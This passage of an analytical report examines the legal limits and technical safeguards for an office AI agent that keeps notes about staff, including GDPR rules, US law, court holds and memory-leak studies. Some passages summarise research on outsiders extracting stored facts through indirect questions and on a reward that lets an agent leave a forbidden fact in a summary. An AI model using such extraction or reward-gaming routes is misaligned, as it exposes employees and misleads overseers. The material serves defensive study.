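The company must tell staff in advance what it uses their data for and how long it keeps the data. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, an employee can ask for a copy of the agent's note about them and for its purpose, recipients and planned storage period. National law may allow the company to delay an answer that would wreck an investigation, but the company can't treat every weak suspicion as an investigation.

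The right of access also covers logs. In *Pankki S* (2023), a Finnish bank employee who was also a customer learned that colleagues had looked at his data. The bank had been checking whether he had a conflict of interest and found that he did not. The Court of Justice held that he was entitled to know when and why his colleagues had consulted his data, but normally not who they were. An employee could likewise ask when and why the office agent opened the two claims.

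Article 17 requires the company to erase the note once it is no longer needed for its purpose. The employee can also object to the note under Article 21, and the company must then delete it unless it shows compelling grounds to keep it or needs it for a legal claim. Proving that every copy has been deleted is both a legal and a technical problem.

In some cases, Article 18 of the GDPR offers a middle course that resembles sealing. An employee who disputes a note's accuracy can require the company to store it but stop using it while the company checks. An employee who needs the note as evidence can ask the company to keep it on the same terms once the company no longer needs it. This would help someone like John Catt, who needed the police entries to prove that the police had kept them.

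Sealed files make it harder for a company to give employees access to data about them. If a form can be opened only after three matching receipts, the company can't give the employee a copy after the first receipt. It could tell the employee that the form exists, but a court might consider that inadequate. The agent could address this by encrypting a second copy that only the employee can decrypt.

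A running evidence score raises a separate problem under Article 22, which restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. CIANum reads the Court of Justice's 2023 judgment on SCHUFA's credit scores as requiring human involvement that genuinely influences the outcome. A finance manager who disciplined every employee with a score above 4.6 without opening the receipts would not meet that standard.

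### Building the limits into memory

Article 25 requires a company to build data protection principles into its systems. By default, it may process only the data each purpose needs, which limits how much it collects, how long it stores the data and who can see them. If a memory product automatically extracts facts about staff, the company can't excuse the result by saying that it never changed the settings.

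AEPD's guidance of February 2026 gives the most detailed advice on applying this duty to agents. Under the guidance, memory should hold only what the agent needs to operate. This limit protects both users and third parties, including from the storage of information that someone could use to infer a profile of them. Companies should consider dividing memory into compartments, and they should set strict deletion dates for each category of data. They can also switch off persistent memory for risky subtasks.

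In one of AEPD's examples, an agent handles a customer's complaint and stores the case to improve later answers. AEPD asks whether the memory needs to include personal data about past customers at all. The office agent could similarly remember that taxi firms sometimes send a receipt twice, without keeping a record of whose receipt it learned this from.

Logs need their own limits. The AEPD warns that they can turn into "hyper-surveillance" when they record more about users than privacy and cybersecurity require. It recommends that when several departments share a language model, the model's log record each request's origin and type, but not its content. Each department can then log the content it needs under its own rules. If the company followed this advice, the shared log would show that a budgeting request arrived in May, but would not include the text of the two claims.

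The French advice is more tentative. France's data protection authority (CNIL) and its AI and Digital Council (CIANum) published a joint note on 20 July 2026, which Martin, Coulouvrat and Helloco describe as exploratory in *The French National Data Protection Authority and the AI and Digital Council*. The two bodies suggest that each agent have its own isolated memory, perhaps limited in size, with entries that expire or are replaced by newer ones. They add that it can be hard for someone to find out which agent collected a fact, where it went and whom to ask to delete it. They consider the protection of personal data in agents an unresolved problem and call for guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators.

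An expiry date is easier to justify than a size limit. If new entries pushed out old ones, the agent would keep the receipt longer in a quiet month than in a busy one, for reasons unrelated to the purpose of keeping it.

### When the agent works for a private person

Article 2 exempts what a person does with data in "a purely personal or household activity". Suppose the employee's private agent sorts personal email and detects that a friend has twice asked to borrow money for the same bill. The employee may let the agent store this without a legal basis, a privacy notice or a deletion date.

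The household exemption does not cover activity that reaches beyond private life. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech homeowner installed a camera after attackers broke his windows. Because the camera also filmed a public footpath, the Court of Justice held that the exemption did not apply, though the owner might still have a legitimate interest in filming. A home agent that watches the street through a doorbell camera would probably fall under the GDPR for the same reason. So would one used for paid work, or one that publishes its notes about the neighbours.

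A customer's household exemption doesn't cover the company that provides the agent. According to the GDPR's preamble, the law still applies to those who supply the means for household processing. The friend who asked for money may therefore have claims against the company that stores the agent's memory, even if they have none against the employee.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies for the whole EU, warned on 4 December 2026 that people who write to someone with an AI agent are likely to have no idea that the agent can read their messages (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026). Several companies had planned to train AI models on private messages that agents extracted. They dropped these plans after the Commission told them that such training seriously intrudes on users and non-users and breaches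 the GDPR.

The statement covers only training, so it doesn't settle whether an agent may remember the friend's message. But the friend is as unaware of the agent's memory as of any training, and the Data Protection Commission plans to examine other data protection issues with agents.

### Whether the GDPR has changed

None of the provisions discussed above had changed by early December 2026, though amendments were under negotiation. The European Commission proposed them in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament can start only once Parliament has its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). By mid-November, members of Parliament had tabled 1,840 amendments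 (Alexandersson, *EU:s nya dataskyddsregler*, 2026).

The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states rejected this and proposed standards for pseudonymised data instead. The narrower definition could have helped an outside service that holds only coded labels for sealed notes, but it would have made little difference to a company that can look up its own receipt numbers.

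The most disputed proposal concerns the legal basis for AI. noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, argues in *AI* that the member states' text would presume a legitimate interest whenever a company processes personal data "in the context of AI". White describes the same part more mildly, as clarifying the lawful ground and the need for safeguards. If noyb is right, the company would no longer have to pass the balancing test before its agent worked with expense files. It would still need a specified purpose and an end date, because Article 5 applies even when processing has a legal basis. Employees would also keep their right to object.

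The Brussels Times reports that member states also want to make it easier for organisations to handle "unfounded or excessive" requests. Depending on the final wording, this could affect an employee who asks for the agent's notes during a dispute over dismissal. The proposed change to purpose limitation is narrower. A working paper from the Council of the EU would treat scientific research as compatible with the original purpose without a further test. This would not cover a company looking for expense fraud.

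A separate package, Omnibus IV, eases the GDPR's record-keeping duties for medium-sized companies, as Agence Europe's *New wave of EU simplifications for small mid-cap companies approved* reports. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees may no longer need a register of how they process personal data, unless the processing is likely to be high-risk. The change doesn't let anyone keep a note for longer.

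### Duties to keep records

Other laws require companies to keep records. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and it requires organisations using these systems to keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

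An agent that only drafts travel budgets is probably not high-risk. But the Act's high-risk list includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate the behaviour of workers, so a company that told its agent to collect observations about staff could bring it under the Act. Retention would then create a duty to log, and the logs would hold more data about the employee. The Act does not require logs to include the full text of every file, so a log can record that the agent opened two expense claims at 10.14 without repeating any suspicion about the employee.

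Tax and accounting laws require companies to keep receipts. German businesses, for example, must keep accounting vouchers for eight years, and an employee can't use Article 17 of the GDPR to have a receipt deleted during that time. The exception covers only records the law requires the company to keep, so it doesn't cover the agent's assessment of the receipt.

From July 2027, a new EU regulation on money laundering will explicitly require banks to keep some sub-threshold observations. They must record how they assessed a suspicious transaction even if they decide not to report it, and keep that record until five years after the customer relationship ends. Lawmakers can therefore require retention when they think the harm justifies it. But this rule covers only a particular kind of business and suspicion, and sets the retention period in advance, so an ordinary employer can't rely on it to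 keep observations about taxi fares.

Article 18 of the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires organisations to keep a record of every report they receive, but for no longer than is necessary and proportionate. Under Article 17, they may not collect personal data that are "manifestly not relevant" to handling a specific report, and must delete such data without undue delay if they collect them by accident.

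Suppose a colleague reports that the sales department rigged a public tender, and the agent gathers documents for the investigators. If the duplicate receipt turns up among them, the company must remove it from the case file because it clearly has nothing to do with the tender. That duty does not cover a receipt for a ride to a competitor's office on the night before the bid, which may prove innocent but is not manifestly irrelevant.

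The directive is an imperfect guide to what an agent should remember. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, so the agent does not count as a whistleblower. A padded expense claim is also usually outside its scope, unless national law goes further. More importantly, its test is whether each piece of data is relevant to a specific report. In May nobody has reported anything, so the company has to define in advance what the receipt could be relevant to, which again requires a specified purpose.

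### Limits in the United States

Because the Fourth Amendment doesn't bind private employers, US limits on retention come mainly from state laws and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency.

California's privacy law comes closest to the GDPR. A business may collect, use and keep personal information only as far as is reasonably necessary and proportionate to the original purpose of collection, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context. It must also disclose how long it intends to keep each category, or how it decides. Since 2023 these rules have applied to employees' information at businesses large enough to fall under the law.

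California's right to deletion is narrower than Europe's because it applies only to information that the business collected from the person. An agent's conclusion about an employee, or a remark it found in someone else's email, may therefore fall outside it. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that the right to know covers inferences a business has drawn, so an employee might be able to read the agent's conclusion but not have it erased.

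Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, in effect since October 2025, has a stricter test, under which a company may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service that the person has requested. Read literally, this test would make it difficult for a consumer agent to store anything about a customer's friends, who have requested nothing, although the Act has exceptions for purposes such as preventing fraud. The Act doesn't protect the employee with the taxi receipt, because it excludes people acting in an employment context.

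Federal rules on children's privacy apply to online services that are aimed at children under 13 or know they are dealing with such children. These services may not keep the children's personal information indefinitely, and they must have a written retention policy that gives the business need for the data and a deletion date. The rules apply to information collected online from a child, so they probably don't cover a note that a teacher's agent makes after reading an email about a pupil's bruises.

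The FTC has also treated excessive retention as an unfair or deceptive practice. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over allegations that its Alexa voice assistant kept children's recordings indefinitely, and kept transcripts after parents had asked for deletion. A transcript of a deleted recording is much like an agent's summary of a deleted episode. In 2024 the agency brought cases against InMarket, which had kept people's location data for five years, and Blackbaud, which supplies software to charities. Blackbaud had kept data on former and potential customers for years before a hacker stole it. All three companies settled, so no court tested the agency's reasoning on retention.

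| Law | Does it protect the employee with the receipt? | Limit on collecting or keeping data |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes | No longer than a specified purpose requires |
| California privacy law | Yes, if the company is large enough | No longer than reasonably necessary for a disclosed purpose |
| Maryland privacy law | No | Only what a requested product or service needs |
| Federal children's privacy rules | No | No indefinite retention, and a written deletion date |
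| FTC cases | Uncertain, since they concerned consumers | Decided case by case |

American companies may also have to preserve evidence once they expect a lawsuit. If the employee threatened to sue over a refused credit card, deleting the agent's note could expose the company to penalties, even if the note was due to expire that week under company policy. The company therefore needs a way to pause automatic deletion.

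### What the law leaves to judgement

EU law doesn't allow an agent to keep whatever looks odd for as long as it might be useful, which is the simplest form of the retention view, but it also doesn't require the agent to erase every observation as soon as it decides not to act. A company can keep a note about the duplicate receipt if it names the pattern it is looking for, shows that it needs the note to find that pattern, tells staff, and sets an end date. Restricted retention fits these conditions best, although its legality is untested where sealing prevents the company from answering an access request.

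No statute sets how long the notes may be kept, so the company should base the limit on evidence. If past audits show that dishonest employees usually repeated a duplicate claim within nine months, the company can easily defend a one-year limit but not a five-year one. Without such evidence, it could start with a short period and extend it only for new notes, once it can show that it missed real cases by deleting notes too soon.

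Balancing the company's interests against the employee's is harder. Two careful companies could consider the same receipt and reach different answers, and a regulator might accept both. More serious possible harm strengthens the case for keeping a note, but it also increases the damage to an innocent person if the note is wrong. Someone may lose a credit card over a false note about a taxi fare, but they may lose their job over one about a threat to a colleague.

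## Whether stored observations stay within their purpose

A company can say that it keeps a note about the duplicate taxi receipt only to find repeated claims, but that doesn't control who later reads the note, or why. The agent may mention the receipt during unrelated work, or treat the employee differently because of it. An outsider may get the agent to reveal the note, a court may demand it, or the company may find a new use for it. The retention view is much weaker if any of these is common and hard to prevent.

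### Facts that surface in the wrong task

*FORGETMENOT* tested the free versions of five commercial products in June and July 2026. The researchers invented two people, gave each of them about 83 personal facts, and worked the facts into ordinary requests for help without asking the product to remember anything. They then deleted the chat history, checked the list of memories each product shows its user, and asked about every fact in turn.

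| Product | Facts in the user's memory list | Facts recalled when asked |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 71% |
| Replika | 39% | 48% |
| Copilot | None | 35% |
| Gemini | None | 30% |
| Claude | 25% | 25% |

The gap averaged 21 percentage points, so users could see only about half of what the products recalled. ChatGPT kept all the financial facts and 91% of the health facts. Claude kept the fewest facts overall but also kept all the financial ones. Most products stored more when the user pasted in text that happened to contain a phrase such as "remember this". Total storage rose by 25 points for Copilot and 16 for Claude. An office agent that reads staff mail will often encounter such phrases, but the audit tested only facts about the account holder.

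Gemini was the only product that would send an email on its own, so the researchers used it to test whether stored facts reach other people. In 31.9% of attempts, the email included a stored fact that nobody had mentioned in that session. Of the 83 facts, 59 leaked at least once, including a home address, an immigration status and a miscarriage. The prompts were designed to draw facts out, so the result is good evidence that such leaks can happen but doesn't measure how often they happen in ordinary emails.

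In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested more ordinary requests. They gave language models about 147 facts about each of ten invented people and asked for messages to recipients such as a landlord, a bank or a doctor. Each recipient needed some of the facts but should not have received others. Across five runs of every task, the share of facts that reached a wrong recipient at least once was 15% for GPT-4o, 25% for GPT-5, 44% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 69% for Qwen-3 32B. In one case, a model told an emergency room about a withheld bonus. GPT-4o leaked the least, but it passed on only 44% of the facts that recipients needed.

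These figures grow with use. GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40, and it reached 25% only when it attempted each task five times. If *p* is the chance that one unrelated task reveals a fact, and the tasks are independent, the chance that *n* tasks reveal it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the agent has a 1% chance of disclosing the taxi receipt in each task, it has a 63% chance of disclosing it within 100 tasks, but an 18% chance within 20. An expiry date therefore limits disclosure as well as mistaken suspicion.

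The models were better at choosing the right subject than the right details. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office most of the financial facts the office needed, but also 14% of the financial facts it should not have received. The October request for a company credit card could lead to the same mistake.

*CIMemories* has weaknesses as a measure. The judgments about which facts were appropriate to share came from GPT-5, although the researchers used only the cases where three simulated attitudes to privacy agreed. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) did not use the dataset because many of its memories make sense only together and the released version lacks many labels.

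Some later models did better on a different test. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 cases in which a stored fact was irrelevant to the user's question. A model failed a case if the fact inappropriately influenced at least one of three answers. The median failure rate was 53%, but Claude Opus 4.5 failed 18% of cases and GPT-5.2 only 4%. The researchers had selected cases that tend to cause failures, so everyday rates should be lower. Ignoring irrelevant memories also need not stop an agent from using helpful ones, since Opus 4.5 failed to use a helpful memory in only 2% of a separate set of tests.

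*Privacy Collapse* (2026) found, however, that further training on harmless-looking data can make a model worse at judging which memories to share. A company that adapts its agent to expense work should therefore repeat its privacy tests afterwards.

### Facts that no single note contains

Checking each note separately for sensitive content misses facts that emerge only from several notes. For *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 288 invented histories containing such facts. In one, four sessions together reveal that the user is repaying rent arrears through a scheme at a neighbourhood centre. The later task, asking a letting office for a new payment date, doesn't require mentioning the scheme.

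The researchers ran six memory systems with a small open model and told it not to volunteer private facts. The model still disclosed the complete hidden fact in 6% to 14% of cases, depending on the memory system. These disclosures, made during routine work, support the factual claim behind the mosaic theory.

They then tried five safeguards. The results for one of the memory systems, A-Mem, were:

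| Safeguard | Cases with disclosure | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 20% |
| Stronger privacy instructions | 13% | 20% |
| Separate labels in place of shared names | 6% | 19% |
| Masking or generalising personal details | 0% | 5% |
| Retrieving only one record | 0% | 13% |
| A second model that filters each answer | 0% | 28% |

Instructions barely helped in this system, though they roughly halved disclosure in another, MemGPT. The filter appears to work best, but it had extra information about what each task permitted. It raised the completion rate mainly on tasks that required the model to leave out private details. Even without safeguards, the model completed only a fifth of the tasks, so safeguards might affect completion differently with a stronger model.

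The separate labels are the most useful idea for an office agent. A model normally connects records through a name or code they share. In the study, a different label replaced that name or code in each place. In 207 cases where every sensitive detail stayed readable, disclosure still fell from 16% to 8% with A-Mem, and from 15% to 2% with MemGPT. If each note about a duplicate receipt has its own label, and only a separate key service can match the labels to an employee, it will be harder for the agent to assemble a dossier by accident. However, the model also refused more requests with these labels, because some tasks need the same connections.

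### Checks before the agent reads a note

Filtering memories before they reach the model avoids relying on the model to decide which ones to use, but a crude filter removes useful memories too. Pulipaka and colleagues tried loading only memories that closely resembled the user's question. The strictest setting they report cut the average failure rate on irrelevant memories from 50% to zero but raised the rate on useful ones from 20% to 97%. When another language model chose the memories instead, the failure rate fell from 50% to 31% on irrelevant memories and rose from 19% to 27% on useful ones.

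A rule about people works better than a rule about resemblance. In the system that Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, describes, each memory carries a list of the people who were present when the agent recorded it. The system loads the memory only if everyone in the current conversation is on that list:

current viewers ⊆ original audience

The symbol ⊆ means that everyone in the first group is also in the second. If the system can't tell who is present, it loads only public information. When it merges several memories into one, only people who could see all the originals may see the merged memory.

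Liu tested the rule on 10,000 invented histories. None of the 200,000 texts prepared for the model under the rule contained a forbidden memory, compared with 82% of those prepared by an ordinary search without it. The rule also helped the system find memories that the people present were allowed to see, because forbidden ones no longer took up space in the search results.

The zero follows from the rule itself, so the test mainly confirms that the software applied the rule correctly. An earlier paper, *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026), found that the system could not check summaries that combined facts from several conversations unless it recorded where each fact came from. Without those records, it had to withhold the summaries from everyone except the agent's owner. A profile entry such as "unreliable with expenses" could be such a summary.

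For the taxi receipt, the audience might be the employee and the finance staff who handle claims. A sales manager who asked about the credit card would get an answer prepared without the note. But if someone in finance asked the same question, the note would pass the check, because the rule limits who may see a memory but not what they may use it for. In an office, the employer is the owner and so passes every check.

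The company could add a second label for purpose, so that the receipt loads only during expense checks. The software would be simple, but it would rely on somebody describing each task honestly. SP-Mem, which keeps exact private details out of searchable memory, doesn't solve this problem either, because it releases those details when the user consents.

### Notes that change later behaviour

A stored note can also distort an agent's work when nobody is trying to misuse it. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents behave as ordinary memories accumulate across five streams of work: an invented medical practice, an invented university registrar's office, real mailboxes from the energy company Enron, and two platforms for agents that operate a developer's computer. The study compared eight memory designs on the three office streams.

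The researchers built a memory from the first part of each stream, froze it, and tested it on 40 fixed messages. They then repeated the tests with memories built from progressively longer parts. They used the same messages each time because counting mistakes over time would have been misleading. Enron's mail became more sensitive as the company approached collapse, and even an agent without memory made more mistakes. The researchers attributed an unsafe answer to memory only if the agent answered safely without memory and the unsafe answer could be traced to a stored record.

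On the two invented office streams, the rate of such violations rose to between 30% and 50% for designs that search widely through old records. It stayed mostly between 10% and 20% for a design that favours recent material. The rates on Enron's mail were lower, at roughly 5% to 15%, but also rose as the memory grew. Shuffling the messages did not remove the trend, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order.

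One failure began with two permitted emails about severance pay, which gave one employee £15,000 and another £25,000. The memory system summarised them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email.

The absolute rates are overestimates. An automated judge identified the unsafe answers, and when people checked 855 pairs of answers, they agreed with only half of the violations it had attributed to memory. Some of the test messages were also chosen because an agent had failed on them before. The upward trend is more reliable, since the judge's errors did not appear to depend on how much the agent remembered.

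The computer-operating agents provide firmer evidence because the researchers could detect leaks by searching for planted passwords. Each agent had saved a note about how to carry out a routine job. With no other memories, no agent exposed a password. After the researchers added harmless developer notes totaling about 20,000 tokens (short pieces of text), agents exposed a password in two to seven of only 20 jobs (10% to 35%), depending on the model and platform. No agent flagged the problem.

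An instruction such as "check this employee's claims for duplicates" could persist similarly, because the agent may follow its own old note without checking whether it still makes sense. The study counted leaks, unauthorised promises and outdated facts, but did not measure unfair treatment of the people in the notes. The credit-card experiment could measure this, using the same kind of paired tests with and without memory.

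Two safeguards have some support. The design that favours recent material kept violations low, which is another argument for early expiry. The researchers also built a monitor that checks the retrieved memories before the agent answers. It caught 97% of violations on the medical stream and 98% on the registrar stream, but about half of its warnings were false alarms. They did not measure how much harm a company would prevent by acting on the warnings.

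### Extraction by outsiders

Studies of memory-equipped agents have found that outsiders can sometimes extract private information without special access to the system. Commercial products resist some of these attempts, but inconsistently. In the *FORGETMENOT* tests, Copilot replied that it didn't know a user's birth date when asked directly, then disclosed it in response to a different kind of request. No single kind of question revealed everything, so a company can't establish that its agent no longer stores information about an employee simply by asking it.

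Refusals also protect some facts better than others. The products refused most often when asked for identifiers such as passport numbers, and seldom when asked for preferences. A filter for identity numbers would probably let through a remark that someone claimed a taxi fare twice.

Liu's audience rule is the best-supported defence, because an outsider in the conversation can't extract a note that the system never loaded. It also keeps text planted by an attacker from reaching people outside its original audience. But the rule relies on the system identifying everyone correctly, and it doesn't control what the agent does after loading a note. An agent that works alone for its owner may have every memory available while it reads mail from strangers and sends replies. The Gemini test exposed this weakness. It is safest to keep suspicions out of any session that handles outside mail. A sealed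 form does this automatically, as long as the agent can't reach the key.

### Court orders and legal holds

These software checks cannot stop a court from demanding the records. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles, and wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT had reproduced them. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

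The order covered the free version of ChatGPT and most paid ones. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers whose contracts meant OpenAI kept no logs of their requests. OpenAI objected, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. Wang also turned down a user who asked to join the case to defend his privacy.

The two sides later agreed to end the arrangement, and OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025. It still had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving chats from certain accounts the news organisations had identified.

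In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a random sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The chats dated from December 2022 to November 2024, so ordinary retention had been enough to expose them. The news organisations had earlier asked for 120 million. OpenAI objected that almost all the chats were irrelevant and offered to search for the relevant ones instead. Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026, relying partly on the removal of identifying details and on a confidentiality order.

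Sampling cut the disclosure to a sixth of what the news organisations had wanted, and the confidentiality order limits what their lawyers may do with the chats. Removing names is a weaker protection, since language models can use the remaining details to match people to their writing. Nobody consulted the users who wrote the chats or the friends, colleagues and relatives they had written about.

A company with an office agent could face a similar demand on a smaller scale. If the employee sued over the refused credit card and argued that colleagues with similar lapses had received one, the duty to preserve evidence would probably cover the notes about those colleagues too. The company would have to stop scheduled merging from overwriting any of these notes. Notes about the colleagues would then stay on file until the lawsuit ended, even though the colleagues had no part in it.

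Wang's instruction to set the data apart suggests a way to limit the damage. The company can move a complete copy of the relevant notes to a store that only its lawyers can open, and still delete them from the agent's memory on the usual date. The notes would remain available as evidence but could no longer influence the agent's work. However, a judge can order the company to use any keys it holds, so this protection is limited. The only dependable safeguard is to have deleted the notes on a regular schedule before anyone expected a dispute.

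### New uses for old notes

The organization that keeps a note may also change what the note is used for. Singapore's government said it would use data from its TraceTogether app only to trace contacts of people with COVID-19. In January 2021 it disclosed that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had done so in a murder case. Parliament then passed a law that limited this use to seven categories of serious crime. The data had not leaked and the police had legal power to obtain it, but many users had relied on the government's narrower promise.

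AI companies have found new uses for conversations too. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and ads they see, starting that December in most countries. In a December 2026 statement, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said that several other companies had planned to train models on private messages that agents had extracted, but dropped the plans after it objected.

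In an office, the pressure to use stored observations for another purpose is likely to come from a reasonable-sounding request. A year after the taxi receipt, the company may need to cut ten jobs, and a manager may ask the agent which sales staff are least reliable. The GDPR would make this use hard to justify, but the law mostly takes effect after the misuse, and the employee may never learn what the agent consulted.

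In Liu's system, an authorised person can open one specific memory to one additional audience, and the permission doesn't carry over to summaries made from it. The company could adapt this by requiring a similar decision for each note, with a recorded reason, before anyone uses it for a new purpose. A manager then could not repurpose the whole store with one question. Nobody has measured how well such a rule would restrain the people who run the system, and they could always change it.

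### How far a company can rely on confinement

A company that gives its agent one general memory and tells it to be discreet should expect the agent to bring up the taxi receipt in the wrong task eventually. Better models do this less often, but even a low rate adds up over hundreds of tasks, and the employee can't tell when it happens.

A note is confined much more dependably when software decides, before the model reads anything, whether the note may enter the session. The note about the receipt would go in a separate file that only the expense-checking task can open, with a receipt number in place of the employee's name. This should keep it from the sales manager and from strangers who write to the agent, but a court or an employer determined to use it could still obtain it. The company should therefore store only what it would be prepared to show the employee in a dispute.

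## How a retention rule could be trained and audited

Suppose the company adopts a rule for its office agent. During expense checks, the agent may note a duplicate receipt in a separate file that can be opened only during those checks, and the note expires after twelve months. If the agent finds a duplicate during other work, such as drawing up a travel budget, it must keep no record of it. The company then has to get the agent to follow this rule and check whether it does. Researchers have tested many of the methods this requires, though mostly with invented secrets and preferences rather than suspicions about colleagues.

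### Instructions, filters and reinforcement learning

The easiest method is to put the rule in the agent's instructions, where staff can read it and the company can change it in a minute. But a model may misapply an instruction even in a simple case. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang et al., 2025) describes a user who adopts a dog named Buddy and later mentions adopting another named Scout. A model that managed its memory by written instructions alone treated the second adoption as a contradiction and deleted the memory of the first.

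A memory system's published description is also weak evidence of what it stores. OpenAI's guidance describes ChatGPT's memory mainly as a store of preferences, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found entries about sensitive health matters, including one user's treatment for opioid addiction. OpenAI wrote that guidance for users, so the model may never have received it as an instruction.

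Instructions can still help. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a survey of 180 sources, reports a simulation in which researchers told a support agent not to state or assume personal characteristics the user had not raised. The record that built up over several sessions then revealed less about the user. However, *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) compared thirteen memory configurations and found that their failures to forget depended on where the language model sat in the system, not on the wording of its prompt.

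A filter checks proposed notes before they reach memory. It runs outside the agent, so the company can test and replace it separately, but it misses any notes that reach memory by another route.

*Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how well filters choose which sessions to store. It used 20 invented users with different habits. One user might plan a honeymoon with the agent over several months but ask for recipes only occasionally, while another might do the reverse. After each session, a filter decided whether the session belonged to a long project and was worth storing. A perfect filter, which was given the right answers, clearly improved what the agents remembered when storage was limited. Real filters improved it only slightly or made it worse.

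These filters' errors matter more when they enforce a retention rule than when they are used for convenience. With GPT-5 mini, the filter with the best overall score skipped only 2% of the sessions worth storing, but it stored 65% of those not worth storing. Another filter stored only 21% of the sessions not worth storing, but it skipped 29% of those worth storing. The best-scoring filter also kept storing sessions after a long project had ended because it still assigned them to that project. The same could happen after a company stops looking for duplicate receipts, so a fixed end date is safer than a filter's judgement. The filters also can't correct an entry once the system has wrongly stored it, according to In and colleagues.

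Some filters run later and prune what the agent has already stored. Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *FSFM*, scored records from a China Mobile customer assistant and deleted the lowest-scoring ones until 70% of the storage was in use:

score = 0.4 × content quality + 0.3 × business value + 0.2 × current relevance + 0.1 × risk

The risk score was −10 for dangerous content and −2 for sensitive personal data. The filter deleted all the dangerous records but kept 53% to 54% of the sensitive ones. The weights help explain this, because a sensitive record loses only 0.2 points (0.1 × 2), while one extra point for content quality adds 0.4. A detailed note about the taxi receipt could therefore outrank a vague note that contains nothing sensitive.

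The filter also kept nearly all the generic records but 70% to 71% of the important ones, about as many as random deletion would have kept. This suggests that the score did not rank records as Gu and colleagues intended. They counted only what remained in storage, so they did not learn whether the assistant could still reveal a deleted record through a summary.

A more promising filter tests a note before storing it. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague. A system mistakenly records that the user is vegetarian and later refuses to recommend a steakhouse for the user's birthday. The filter generates three future requests: one where the note should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where it could do harm. It compares the model's answers with and without the note and adds up the effects.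 A helpful effect on the first request counts +1, and a harmful effect on the third counts −1.5.

Whether the agent should store the note about the taxi receipt depends on which later tasks can read it. If the note helped with an expense check but distorted the answer to the October question about a company credit card, the total would be −0.5 and the filter would reject it. If the credit-card task could not open the note, the total would be +1.

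The filter agreed with users' own decisions in 75% of 1,079 cases, only slightly more than the 72% that storing everything would have achieved. When cases to store and cases to reject are weighted equally, the filter scored 64%, against 50% for storing everything. It is better than no filter, but the company could not rely on it alone.

Reinforcement learning has a model try different actions and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Yan and colleagues used it to train a memory manager, which adds, updates or deletes an entry, or does nothing, for each new piece of information. Another model then answers a question from the resulting memory, and the manager's reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the right one and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to label each operation as right or wrong.

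The method needed only 152 training questions. On 1,307 test questions about long dialogues, the trained system scored 45.0 on a 100-point measure of word overlap with the right answers, compared with 30.4 for Mem0, a memory system that relies on written instructions. But a version trained to copy GPT-5's choices scored 42.8, so imitating good examples was enough for most of the improvement. Yan and colleagues consider it impractical to label every memory operation, but a company could probably write enough examples to start training a narrow rule about receipts this way.

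The reward in *Memory-R1* does not penalize the agent for keeping information it should not keep. If a later question asks who claimed a taxi fare twice, the agent earns 1 for having kept the receipt.

Other systems combine several reward terms. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) also rewards compact memory and has a checker score each change, while *Agentic Memory* (2026) subtracts penalties for violations such as overflowing the context window. A short, accurate note about the receipt could still score well on all of these. Gu and colleagues describe reinforcement learning for forgetting but do not test it.

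### A reward that covers every store

A reward for a retention rule needs at least three terms. This one is an illustration, not a tested design:

reward = task success − 2 × forbidden items still recoverable − needed items lost

Suppose the agent has finished the May travel budget. It has written a note about the duplicate receipt, and a session summary mentions both the receipt and the sales team's hotel rates. The rule forbids keeping the receipt, but the agent needs the hotel rates for the next budget. If the trainers check only the main store, they will not find the receipt in the summary. With invented but plausible averages, the rewards would be:

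| What the agent does | Task success | Needed items lost | Reward, main store checked | Reward, every store checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the note and the summary | 0.90 | 0 | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| Deletes the note, leaves the summary | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | −1.10 |
| Deletes the note, rewrites the summary | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Deletes both | 0.60 | 1 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

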